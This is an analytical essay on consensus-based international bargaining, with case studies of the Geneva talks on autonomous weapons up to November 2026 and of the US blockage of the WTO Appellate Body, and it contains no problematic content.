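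Suppose each of ten states is equally likely to gain 3 from a measure or to lose 1. On average the group gains 10, so the measure should usually go ahead. But the chance that all ten states gain is only 1 in 1,024, so the winners will almost always have to compensate some losers. A winner can then pretend to be a loser and collect money instead of paying it. In a group of two, this is risky because the lie may well block the deal. In a group of a hundred, one more claim hardly affects the outcome, so everyone is tempted to make one. The claims soon add up to more than the measure is worth.

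The theorem fits AI talks imperfectly because governments that face the same technology probably don't have independent values, and few states matter to frontier AI. Still, it suggests that a forum of all UN members would find it harder to get unanimous consent than a group of five would, even if every government would benefit from a deal.

### Why lasting agreements take longer

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that governments can take longer to settle when a deal promises decades of benefits. A long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, because a government that cheats has more to lose from retaliation. But it also makes good terms more valuable, so governments bargain harder over them.

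In Fearon's model, two states can choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has its own favourite. They wait, paying a cost for every year without an agreement, until one gives in. Suppose a deal divides a yearly benefit of 1. If neither state gives in at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x − y is the yearly difference between the deals, c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no deal, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. The delay gets longer if the states care more about the future, if the deals differ more or if waiting is cheaper.

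Fearon sets the difference at 1, both costs at 5 and the discount rate at 10% a year. The expected delay is then one year, and the states have a 63% chance of agreeing within that year. If they discount the future by only 5%, the same formula gives an expected delay of two years, and the chance of a deal in the first year drops to about 39%. (These figures are for the slowest way the game can play out. In other equilibria, one side may give in immediately.)

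In another version of the model, neither state knows how much the other loses by waiting, which can be anywhere from 1 to 2 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, a state that loses 2 a year gives in at once, one that loses 1.5 waits about four years, and one that loses 1.1 waits about seventeen. A state shows that its losses are low by continuing to wait. A leading developer that does well without any agreement would be near the low end of the range, so it would hold out for a long time.

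Fearon finds some support for this in trade talks. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only when the US negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. Deadlines the negotiators set themselves had little effect. Governments also tend to take a long time to settle border disputes, where they expect the agreement to last, but often agree quickly on short-lived matters such as a joint intervention in currency markets. Fearon calls these comparisons rough. The theory is also incomplete, because when states can choose among many possible compromises, some models predict immediate agreement and others predict long delays.

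### Hiding behind another objector

A single veto is enough to stop a decision, so other members that dislike the measure can keep quiet. Suppose a state J would lose 2 from inspections, and any state that objects openly loses 1 in goodwill. If nobody else objects, J will object, because losing 1 is better than losing 2. If H has already objected, J can stay silent or even speak in favour of inspections without losing anything.

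The member that speaks up will tend to be the one that worries least about its reputation. Verfassungsblog (2026) observes that in EU foreign policy, governments with other European projects to protect have to choose their fights carefully, whereas Hungary under Viktor Orbán had stopped caring about its reputation.

Ukraine's application to join the EU shows how other members' doubts can emerge once the loudest objector is gone. Hungary had blocked the opening of membership negotiations since June 2024, Euronews reports. Within a fortnight of Orbán's election defeat in April 2026, doubts were surfacing elsewhere, according to Kyiv Post, including a Franco-German proposal for an "associate membership" without voting rights or access to the budget. European Pravda's *Who is the new Hungary?* (2026) estimated in May that nearly a dozen states might object if they had to vote immediately on opening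 all parts of the negotiations.

It happened again in June, when Hungary's new government formally vetoed a procedural step. Several other states also disliked the faster pace but stayed in the background, according to a Hungarian newspaper report (Papp, 2026, *Először vétózott a Tisza-kormány az Európai Unióban, de voltak azért csendestársai*).

Much of this evidence comes from unnamed officials and commentators, and people who want Ukraine in the EU may be quick to suspect hidden opponents. But the Franco-German proposal was public and appeared very soon after Orbán's defeat. RBC-Ukraine, relaying a Politico report, also cites an EU official who said opponents could no longer hide behind Orbán.

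Members that oppose a decision can shelter behind another member's veto, so the public record of vetoes is a poor guide to how much opposition there is. Carnegie Endowment (2023) cites a count of at least thirty EU vetoes on foreign and security policy between 2016 and 2022, and considers this a small part of the total because governments may also block decisions informally. Even a complete list could undercount opponents, because it might show one objector when ten members were opposed.

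It also means that a deal with H may not be enough. If the others pay H to withdraw its objection, J has to reveal its own and may ask for a payment too. The others could instead start with the quiet objectors. In the 1980s, Britain was the most reluctant member when EU governments were negotiating limits on pollution from large power plants. According to Hovi and Sprinz, the others compensated Britain's former allies until it stood alone, and it then agreed to the limits.

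### Perhaps there is no price

Many people who follow AI diplomacy doubt the bargaining story's assumption that the leading AI states would agree if offered enough. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that the United States needs very little from other countries on AI, since it can regulate its own companies whenever it wants. Inspections would also force both the United States and China to expose confidential models and training processes. On this view, the two governments are opponents of an agreement, and calling them holdouts encourages others to keep looking for an offer that will never work.

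Chatham House, a policy institute in London, makes much the same case. It holds that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through treaties and that China cannot accept outside access to model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. (It also cites Leicht, so these are probably not two independent judgements.)

The example claims that H would lose more than 18 by complying. That is quite plausible if inspectors can open and copy anything, but much less obvious for every possible agreement. Leicht lists things that the United States might want outside AI, including manufacturing, cooperation on export controls, military bases and intelligence. If it would accept any of these in return for some limit on AI, a deal is possible, though an AI body could not offer it alone. Leicht replies that the United States is currently unwilling to make even small concessions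 to its allies. This is a good reason to expect no deal soon, but one government's approach to diplomacy can change.

Scholars have had the same argument about the Cold War. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most US officials in the 1950s preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could conceivably get from the Soviet Union. Fearon thinks they may have been holding out for better terms instead, and points to a June 1955 memo by John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state. Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output forever, and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. He seems to have been waiting for a better offer. But American conduct looked the same from the outside under either explanation, and scholars still disagree even with the archives open.

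Compliance also became less intrusive. The Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory because it expected the inspectors to spy. In the early 1960s satellites made it possible to count missiles, and by 1972 the Soviet Union and the United States had agreed on limits that each could check without entering the other's territory. Fearon argues that states don't bargain seriously until they think they can monitor a deal. Before then they may sign vague texts, discuss how monitoring could work or not negotiate at all. AI diplomacy has produced plenty of vague texts, which may mean that the leading states oppose an agreement, or only that nobody trusts the available ways of checking compliance.

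A verification method that kept model weights secret might therefore turn some opponents into holdouts. Leicht accepts that researchers have made progress on the technology, but doubts that suspicious governments would trust it. That seems right for now. The United States and the Soviet Union also distrusted each other, but each owned its satellites and did not have to rely on anyone else's equipment.

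### Telling a hold-out from an opponent

Euronews notes that the EU has no formal way to distinguish a veto that protects a vital interest from one used as leverage, and that governments present every veto as a defence of sovereignty. Governments have no reason to help outsiders tell the two apart. Their behaviour after receiving an offer is better evidence of their motives.

The best evidence that a state is holding out for a concession is that it drops its veto once it gets what it asked for. According to The Parliament Magazine, Hungary delayed a package of EU sanctions on Russia for 26 days, until the other members exempted it and two other states from an oil embargo. Hungary was plainly holding out then, but the later dispute over Ukraine's membership is harder to read. According to *Ukraine’s last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut* (Zoria, 2026), Hungary stopped blocking half of the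 remaining negotiations after Ukraine changed its rules on minority languages, but kept blocking the rest. It may have been trading its consent for one concession at a time, or it may really have objected to what was left.

Naming a condition for lifting a veto does little to show that the objection is negotiable. In 2010 Pakistan blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan has blocked the start of talks* (2010), its ambassador said it could not accept negotiations "in the foreseeable future", which sounds like outright opposition. By 2012 Pakistan had set the condition that the talks cover the reduction of existing stocks, as Zughni reports in *Pakistan Blocks CD Agenda Again*. A state can choose such a condition because it expects the others to refuse, so they can find out whether the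 objection is negotiable only by meeting the condition. Pakistan denied that one state was to blame, and Dawn reports that it argued other items on the agenda, such as nuclear disarmament, also lacked consensus.

Offering an exemption is a sharper test. In the first example, H gained 3 from inspections elsewhere, so it would let them go ahead if they didn't apply to it. A state that would be exempt from a rule and still blocks it probably opposes the rule itself. It might fear that the rule will set a precedent or hurt its companies abroad. The test only works for measures that are worth having without that state. Exempting the leading developer from frontier AI inspections, for example, could defeat their purpose.

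A hold-out should also become more flexible when waiting becomes more harmful to it, for instance just before a deadline it believes in or when the others can credibly go ahead without it. An opponent has no such reason to change its position. If H would lose 22 by complying, it would welcome a deadline that only threatens to end the talks.

A friendly proposal is weak evidence that a government wants an agreement. In 1955 the United States offered the Soviet Union mutual aerial inspection, called "Open Skies". Fearon writes that Dulles supported the offer to deflect public pressure for arms control while the arms race continued. A government that proposes an AI agreement that its rival is sure to reject may be doing the same thing.

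AI diplomacy has produced few real tests so far. The softer verb in the weapons talks of November 2026 was not a real test because even an opponent could accept it. A more useful offer would combine a limit that requires the leading state to give something up with a benefit it has openly requested.

### Delay when the technology moves fast

Payoffs in AI can change while delegates are still negotiating, which affects who gains from delay. In a border dispute, they may stay much the same for decades.

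Suppose H's AI industry grows so quickly that its cost of compliance doubles every year, from 5 to 10, 20 and 40. Its loss from joining then rises from 2 to 7, 17 and 37. If the nine can still pay only 18, they can make a deal this year or in the next two, but not in the year after that. By then H has changed from a hold-out to an opponent, even though its views are the same. The nine should therefore make a deal early.

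If the danger grows as well, H may prefer to wait for a larger payment. Suppose the benefit to each of the nine from an agreement with H doubles from 6 to 12 in a year, while the cost to each stays at 4. The most they can pay H together then rises from 18 to 72, far more than H's loss of 7.

Delay can also hurt the leader. If the other states catch up, their systems become more dangerous to H, and H benefits more from their compliance. Once that benefit rises from 3 to 6, H gains 1 from an agreement that binds everyone, even without a payment. A leader should therefore want rules soon if it expects to lose its lead, and stall if it expects to extend it. A serious accident could have the same effect as a rival's progress. Chatham House expects that substantive governance may come only after a crisis, when inaction is clearly worse than coordination. Leicht draws a similar lesson from the naval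 treaty of 1922, which stopped an arms race once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships.

Under Fearon's theory, fast progress in AI should give governments less reason to hold out for good terms, because they gain less from those terms if they expect the agreement to be out of date in two years. A short agreement may therefore be easier to reach than a permanent one, although every renewal gives each member a new chance to object.

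But the negotiations take time. Leicht recalls that the EU's AI Act began as a technical law on a marginal subject and almost failed when AI became politically important, because senior politicians reopened compromises their officials had already made. An international treaty would probably take longer to negotiate than a law within one bloc. By the time it was ready to sign, a price H had accepted at the start might look far too low.

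## How single states slowed the autonomous weapons talks

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and still haven't decided whether to write binding rules. Once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, it picks and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. The weapons have advanced much faster than the talks, which makes this the best case in AI diplomacy for seeing how delay happens.

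The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any party can block a decision. They are evidence of how a state can slow a negotiation, but not of how it can disable an inspectorate. Russia did most of the open blocking, and several of its methods had little to do with weapons.

### Agreeing to keep talking, 2014 to 2021

For most of these years, supporters of a treaty have asked for a negotiating mandate, which is a decision by the parties to negotiate a text instead of studying the subject. In 2016 the parties set up an expert group open to all of them, but they did not give it that mandate.

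Busby and Cuthbertson's *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting* (2018) reports that the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia blocked progress towards a treaty in September 2018, after a week of talks. At their annual meeting that November, the parties agreed to continue the talks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Handful of Countries* (2018), a campaign press release, the new round had no clear objective and less meeting time than before. The Arms Control Association attributes the result to Russia, which withheld the consensus needed to open negotiations.

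One of these accounts names five states and the other names only one. Both may be right, since an observer can count every government that dislikes a proposal or only the one that finally stops it.

The parties again failed to agree on regulating autonomous weapons at their Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots military powers stymie ban* (2021) blames major military powers in general. Sources in Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) named Russia, India and the United States among the countries that doubted the need for a treaty.

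Throughout this period the objectors kept agreeing to more talks, which made it hard to accuse them of abandoning the negotiations. Meanwhile, without an agreement, every state could go on developing the weapons.

### Stopping a meeting before it starts, 2023 and 2024

From 2023, Russia also used procedure to slow the talks. Each annual meeting opens by confirming rules of procedure that the parties adopted years earlier. This is a formality unless a party objects, but a single objection prevents the meeting from formally going ahead.

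The dispute was over Chapter 10 of the rules, which covers observers such as the Red Cross, the European Union and campaign groups. It took up almost all of the first day of the November 2023 meeting. Varella (2024), who writes for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that wants a treaty, reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that the dispute recurred a year later. Russia would confirm the rules only if observers were "nonpoliticized" and spoke once each, in a separate informal segment, after states had finished every agenda item.

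At least eleven delegations rejected these terms, including the United States. Austria pointed out that a state that dislikes an observer's speech can already raise a point of order. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the power to reinterpret the rules so heavily. After several hours behind closed doors, the chair gave up, and the meeting continued informally, without confirmed rules. Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024) gives the same account.

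The direct damage was limited. The meeting lost most of one of its three days, but the parties still set their calendar for 2025. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots both spoke in the informal debate, so Russia did not silence the campaigners. The other states could have avoided losing that time by accepting Russia's terms, but that would have rewarded the tactic and probably encouraged more of it.

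Russia's stated complaint is that observers use the floor to make political accusations. Limiting observers would not have stopped states from making the same accusations, as 46 governments did at the 2024 meeting when they jointly expressed deep concern about reports that Russia was breaking the convention in Ukraine.

### A meeting of 31 minutes, 2025

By 2025 the parties had trouble finding a chair for their annual meeting. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) records that in September all three regional groups (the Non-Aligned Movement, the Western group and the Eastern European group) said they had no candidate. In October the Non-Aligned Movement put forward a Ugandan diplomat, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero, on the understanding that the meeting would last one day instead of three and have no general debate.

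The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025). Delegations had submitted 19 working papers, but nobody discussed them. Observers could attend, but they had little to take part in because there was no debate.

No single state shortened this meeting. Varella finds the lack of volunteers unsurprising after years of procedural fights. Those fights are the likeliest explanation, but the official report gives no reason. It does record that the convention was short of money, which may have contributed. The shorter meeting probably did little harm to the work on autonomous weapons, since the expert group had its usual ten days that year. But the shortage of chairs continued. The Eastern European group gave up its turn to name a president for the 2026 review conference, and the Non-Aligned Movement then found nobody, so the parties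 settled on a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, less than five months before the conference opened.

### Rewriting the experts' text, 2026

Since 2024 the expert group had been working on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of comments. The draft changed a great deal during the final session, which ran from 31 August into the early hours of 5 September 2026.

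The most direct evidence comes from speeches that governments made a few days later at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Brazil's delegate complained that the text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, which had been in every earlier version. Cuba's delegate regretted the absence of the ethical considerations.

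None of them named the delegations responsible, but RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* did. It cites the outlet's September report that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending a text in Geneva. They removed a requirement that a human check, before a strike, targets AI had chosen in advance.

These objections carried more weight because the group's mandate was about to run out. The other delegations could either accept a weaker text or have nothing to show for 30 days of formal meetings over three years. An objector in the last week is in nearly the same position as the budget official in Romer and Rosenthal's model, who makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

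Still, the group adopted a report, and the United States, Russia, China and India all agreed to it. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system, which the American delegate said had "long eluded us". It requires control and human judgement so that the use of these weapons complies with international law, and it lists measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. In den Bosch described the agreed elements as "a monumental result". Germany's delegate, who had wanted more in the report, said that such results were rare in Geneva these days.

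Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the report as significantly watered down, but notes that a record number of states now support negotiating binding rules. Panama's delegate pointed out that the elements are not binding.

### "By consensus"

Under its 2023 mandate, which the UN's 2025 report reprints, the expert group had to formulate the elements of an instrument by consensus and also adopt its report by consensus.

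The convention's parties already decide by consensus, but the mandate also requires it for drafting. Otherwise, a group could in principle let the chair record a majority view in the text and seek consensus only on the finished report. Requiring consensus during drafting makes it easier for an objector to strike out single paragraphs while letting the rest through, which is roughly what happened in September 2026.

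The consensus requirement keeps recurring in the talks' documents. The experts' report recommended that the review conference decide on the group's future work by consensus, and under the mandate that the conference adopted in November, states are to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays a Guardian report. States that want a treaty have accepted the requirement each time because the mandate itself needed consensus and the objectors would not have agreed to drop the requirement.

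The 2023 mandate also barred the group from prejudging whether the instrument would be binding, which postponed the main disagreement for three years.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh, from 16 to 20 November 2026, was the obvious moment to begin negotiations based on the experts' elements. Before it opened, Human Rights Watch called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the convention, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed negotiations, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

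| | Task | Time | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Negotiate rules | One year | Binding treaty |
| United States | Work on guidelines | Five years | Non-binding |
| Russia | Keep the expert group as a forum for discussion | No deadline in its September statement | No new restrictions needed |
| Adopted on 21 November | Elaborate an instrument by consensus | Two years | Undecided until 2028 |

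The row for the United States is based on Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). Other reports describe the five years as a period for negotiations, or even for agreeing on a mandate. According to RBC-Ukraine, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the proposal, saying governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

Russia had laid the basis for its procedural objection at the preparatory meeting in September, where its delegate agreed to confirm the rules only on condition that non-governmental groups keep to their specialities and accuse nobody. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026) records the delegate saying that the confirmation would otherwise be "null and void". The concession applied to that three-day meeting and set no precedent. Thöni, in the chair, took note of the remarks without accepting or rejecting them, asked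 for objections, heard none and moved on. This left Russia free to raise the matter again in November.

Russia raised procedural objections on the first day. Alabama Public Radio describes an objection to the agenda, while InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) describes objections to the rules of procedure that led to some formal sessions being cancelled. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, a repost of an AFP report, says Russia objected to letting observers join the debate. Given what Russia said in September, the three reports probably describe the same dispute.

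States then spent much of the week in closed informal sessions. These harmed observers more than the informal sessions in 2024 had, because this time they shut many observers out. Stop Killer Robots complained, according to Anews, that campaigners could not convey humanitarian concerns in many of the discussions. The sessions also excluded states that had not joined the convention, and on the last day the delegation from Egypt, which has signed but not ratified it, shouted at the president in protest.

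On the Thursday, Russia's delegation repeatedly demanded changes to the draft final report, some of them to passages that had nothing to do with autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. The conference lasted only five days, so discussing unrelated passages left less time for the mandate.

Before the talks ended, AFP saw a draft that proposed negotiations towards a "framework protocol". The protocol would mainly have codified the existing law of war as it applies to autonomous weapons, and could have developed further rules "where appropriate". One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations.

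The talks ended after four on Saturday morning. The new mandate, for 2027 and 2028, no longer mentions a protocol or uses the word "negotiate". It covers an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures.

On the final night, the treaty's supporters therefore lost the commitment to a binding form, but perhaps not much content, since both versions started from existing law. They also had less leverage than they might have had. Russia wanted the expert group to continue, and in September its delegate had called discussion in other forums counterproductive. A credible threat to let the group lapse might have moved it. That month Brazil's delegate had ruled out merely continuing the old deliberations, and Panama's had suggested cutting any such talks to five days a year. But in the last hours Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told journalists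 that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands", and an opponent who knows that has little reason to offer more than the minimum.

The procedural disputes also kept the review conference from its broader task of examining how the convention and its protocols, including those on mines and incendiary weapons, are working. On the usual cycle, the next chance comes in 2031. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the lack of a review very unfortunate at a time of growing wars and civilian deaths. Russia may not have minded, since a review would have given dozens of governments another occasion to discuss its conduct in Ukraine.

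Nakamitsu nevertheless described the mandate as a "significant achievement". According to Anews, Nakamitsu stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted one by the end of 2026, but states now had a deadline and a text to produce. Nakamitsu also expected intensive negotiation, whatever the mandate called the work. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told InfoCom the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

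That seems right if the alternative was no mandate. The expert group's old mandate had ended, and without a new one the states with the most advanced weapons would have had no forum in which they were committed to working on a text. The new mandate is a smaller step when compared with the 2023 one. The group has moved from working on "elements of an instrument" to working on an instrument, but the question of legal form has been postponed from 2026 to 2028.

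### Britain, France and Germany

Reports conflict on how isolated Russia was. Antena 3 and RBC-Ukraine, both relaying the Guardian, list Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Turkey among the developers of AI weapons that opposed a new binding law. Both also say that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, which is hard to reconcile with that list.

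Official statements give some evidence of which states supported negotiations. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to move towards negotiating an instrument on the basis of the rolling text. Varella's list of the 42 includes France and Germany but not Britain. At the preparatory meeting a year later, France's delegate said that the next mandate could be one for negotiations, but offered to work on any version that could win consensus. Germany's delegate looked forward to work on "a meaningful instrument". Britain's delegate asked for a mandate that built on the experts' report and commanded broad support, and did not mention negotiations.

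France, Germany and Britain did not call for a binding treaty in their September speeches, and an "instrument" can be a political declaration. In November, France was seeking support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, according to HeadTopics. France therefore doesn't belong on a list of states that opposed binding law outright, and Germany probably doesn't either. Britain is a better fit for that list, although its September statement did not rule out a treaty.

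These differences affect how much blame Russia deserves. If several military powers would have accepted a binding text only reluctantly, Russia's objection spared them an awkward choice. Meyer thought it did. He told AFP that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia.

### The case against a new treaty

Russia objects on substance as well as procedure. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies fully to weapons that use AI. That law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapons they use. Russia sees no convincing reason for extra prohibitions and thinks autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepts that humans must control them, but wants each state to decide how. In a working paper, the Russian Federation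 (2024) made the same case about conventional weapons generally, arguing that states should carry out the existing rules in good faith.

Other governments share parts of this view. The United States has pointed to the possible precision of such weapons, and India's delegate warned against stigmatising new technology. Singapore's delegate argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out, which may be the best argument for patience. On that view, the consensus rule does some good by forcing drafters to produce a text those states might join.

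Supporters of a treaty mostly agree that existing law applies but doubt that it is specific enough. Austria's delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which would result if each state chose its own methods of control, as Russia wants. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that some autonomous weapons are too unpredictable for a commander to judge their effects in advance, which makes the existing duties hard to carry out. It wants states to prohibit those weapons, as well as any that target people.

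The disagreement is largely about who decides what adequate human control means. Russia's position is coherent and could be sincere, but it doesn't explain everything Russia did in Geneva. A government that believes existing law is sufficient has no obvious reason to fight over observers or edit paragraphs about other weapons. The framework protocol would mostly have restated existing law, but Russia may have worried that the clause on further rules would lead to new prohibitions later.

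### The same question in New York

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has taken up autonomous weapons since 2023. Its resolutions aren't binding, but they show what governments do when they can't block a decision.

In November 2023 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a first resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons*. The resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The full Assembly adopted it in December by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and set up consultations in New York, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). In October 2026 the First Committee approved a resolution, backed by 163 states, calling on states to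 negotiate an instrument.

In three years, then, the New York texts went from asking for opinions to calling for negotiations. Over the same period the Geneva mandates moved from elements to an instrument of undecided form. Most of the governments are the same in both places. (A vote in New York is also cheaper, because it starts nothing that a reluctant government would have to carry out.)

The 15 abstentions in 2024 did not change the result. Votes in favour made up 98% of those cast, and would still have made up 90% if all the abstainers had voted no.

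Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) lists Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the three states that voted no in New York in 2024. It also lists India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that have most notably used the consensus rule in Geneva to block proposals for a binding instrument. Of those four, only Russia voted no in New York.

This is what one would expect from governments that weigh the consequences of objecting. A government that votes no in New York loses some goodwill and stops nothing, whereas an objection in Geneva blocks a decision. A government there may not have to object itself if Russia already has.

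The United States also got some of what it wanted in New York without a veto. Human Rights Watch reports that the 2024 resolution contained no mandate to negotiate because a small number of states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed one. The sponsors had the votes to pass a stronger text over American objections. They presumably thought that negotiations without the United States would be worth less, which gave it bargaining power that didn't depend on the voting rule.

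### How well the pattern fits

In AI diplomacy, these talks come closest to a real test of the strategy of abstaining, staying in the negotiations and keeping a veto. The results support two of the strategy's three parts.

Russia stayed in the Geneva talks and kept its veto. In October 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) described the Geneva expert group as the best forum for the subject, and Russian diplomats repeated this in 2026. But Russia voted no in New York in 2024, rather than abstaining, and objected openly in Geneva. Diplomats told the Guardian that it was stalling deliberately and not acting in good faith. In the terms used earlier, Russia looks more like an opponent than a hold-out, although it did consent to the experts' report and the November mandate once they were weak enough.

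The United States comes closer to the full pattern. It did not vote against the 2024 resolution but had helped weaken it beforehand, and in Geneva it favoured the consensus forum while proposing a longer and softer process. But the diplomats who criticised Russia said American delegates were looking for a way to reach consensus, and nobody reported the United States blocking a decision alone in November 2026.

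India and Israel are harder to judge. Human Rights Watch counts them among the blockers, but it campaigns for a treaty and its list covers years of closed meetings. At the 2026 preparatory meeting, India's delegate asked for enough time to continue deliberating, which could be a delaying tactic or a sincere view that the subject is difficult.

A government can prefer Geneva without wanting a veto. South Africa's delegate asked for a clear negotiating mandate and warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because Geneva brings together states with different security interests. In 2024 Brazil accepted that having all the major powers present was an advantage, but said it should not become an excuse for "indefinite delays". Both governments wanted the weapons developers to take part, and keeping them in the talks required consensus. Earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions ended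 in treaties made outside the convention.

It is unclear whether a treaty would exist even if Russia had not taken part. The parties would probably have left Geneva in November with a mandate to negotiate a framework protocol, since only Russia was actively resisting one. But the United States would still have wanted five years and optional guidelines, and it could have stayed out of any protocol. Russia's objections clearly deprived the talks of meeting time, the review of the convention and a firmer mandate, and may have added two years or more to the process.

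The expert group will again need consensus in 2028 on the text of the instrument and on its recommendation on whether to make it binding. Before that, any party can object to the rules of procedure on the first morning.

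## How one member can disable an oversight organ

Russia could delay the autonomous weapons talks, but the talks have no inspectors or judges for it to disable. Some older agreements have an oversight organ, a standing body that inspects, judges or reports on members' compliance. One member stopped the World Trade Organization (WTO) body that hears appeals, and one member ended the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Neither case involves AI, but a consensus-based AI inspectorate would depend on the same kinds of decision.

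### Where an organ needs a fresh yes

Creating an organ takes one decision, and keeping it running takes many. Suppose the council of ten sets up an inspectorate with a yearly budget, a director who serves for four years and a mandate that runs out after five. To work for twenty years, the inspectorate needs twenty budgets, five directors and three renewals. Under consensus, any member can stop any of those 28 decisions. If each member had a 1% chance of objecting each time, independently of the others, the inspectorate would have about a 6% chance of getting through all 28 without an objection. (Real objections are neither random nor independent, so the figure only shows how quickly small risks add up.)

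The members may also have to approve each inspection and adopt the inspectors' reports. Fifty visits a year would add a thousand decisions over the twenty years. A member that objects to a report has a chance to edit it as well as block it, as the weapons experts found in September 2026.

A member that objects to the inspectors' budget is using a right that the agreement gave it, so it keeps its seat and can truthfully claim to honour every obligation. If it locked inspectors out of a data centre instead, it would violate its duties and the other members could punish it.

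The damage an objection does depends on what happens by default when members don't agree. If a mandate expires unless the members renew it, one objection can close the organ. If last year's budget carries over, the organ survives but its funding falls in real terms. Blocking appointments disables the organ more slowly than blocking renewal, because the seats empty one at a time until too few people remain to do the work.

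### The WTO's Appellate Body

If one WTO member accuses another of breaking trade rules and talks fail, a panel decides the complaint. Either side can then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats. Three of its members hear each appeal.

The WTO's founders protected these rulings from vetoes through reverse consensus, under which a proposal passes unless every member agrees to reject it. But they left the choice of judges to ordinary consensus, so a single government can still block appointments.

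The United States refused a second term to one member of the WTO Appellate Body in 2016, though it accepted two new members that November. From 2017 it blocked every appointment and reappointment, according to *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020), an article in an American law journal. Members' terms ran out one after another from June 2017, according to METI's *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a Japanese government paper. Two more terms expired on 10 December 2019, leaving one member, too few to hear a new appeal. The last seat became vacant in late 2020.

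In November 2019, 116 members backed a proposal to start filling the vacancies. Seven years later, 132 of the 166 WTO members sponsored the proposal. The United States rejected it for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

### The American grievances

The USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), from the office of the US Trade Representative, sets out the American case. Its procedural complaints are that the Appellate Body:

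- missed its 90-day deadline for deciding appeals
- let people finish cases after their terms had ended
- reviewed findings of fact, although its job was to review law
- gave opinions on questions it did not need to answer
- expected panels to treat its earlier rulings as precedent
- claimed it could ignore a rule on when to recommend that a member change its measures
- decided matters that belonged to the WTO's members

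The report also argues that the Appellate Body created duties no government had accepted. For example, it prohibited "zeroing", a method the United States used to calculate how far foreign companies were underpricing their exports. More broadly, the United States objects on democratic grounds that three people in Geneva cannot legitimately impose a rule on it without its agreement or the approval of Congress.

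The Appellate Body's defenders among governments and scholars point to its lack of resources and to vague treaty texts that somebody has to interpret, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*. In November 2019 other members also blamed slow appeals on the backlog that the vacancies had caused, so the blockage had worsened one of the problems the United States complained about. But the vacancies can't fully explain the delays, because the American report dates routine delays from 2011, years before the blockage.

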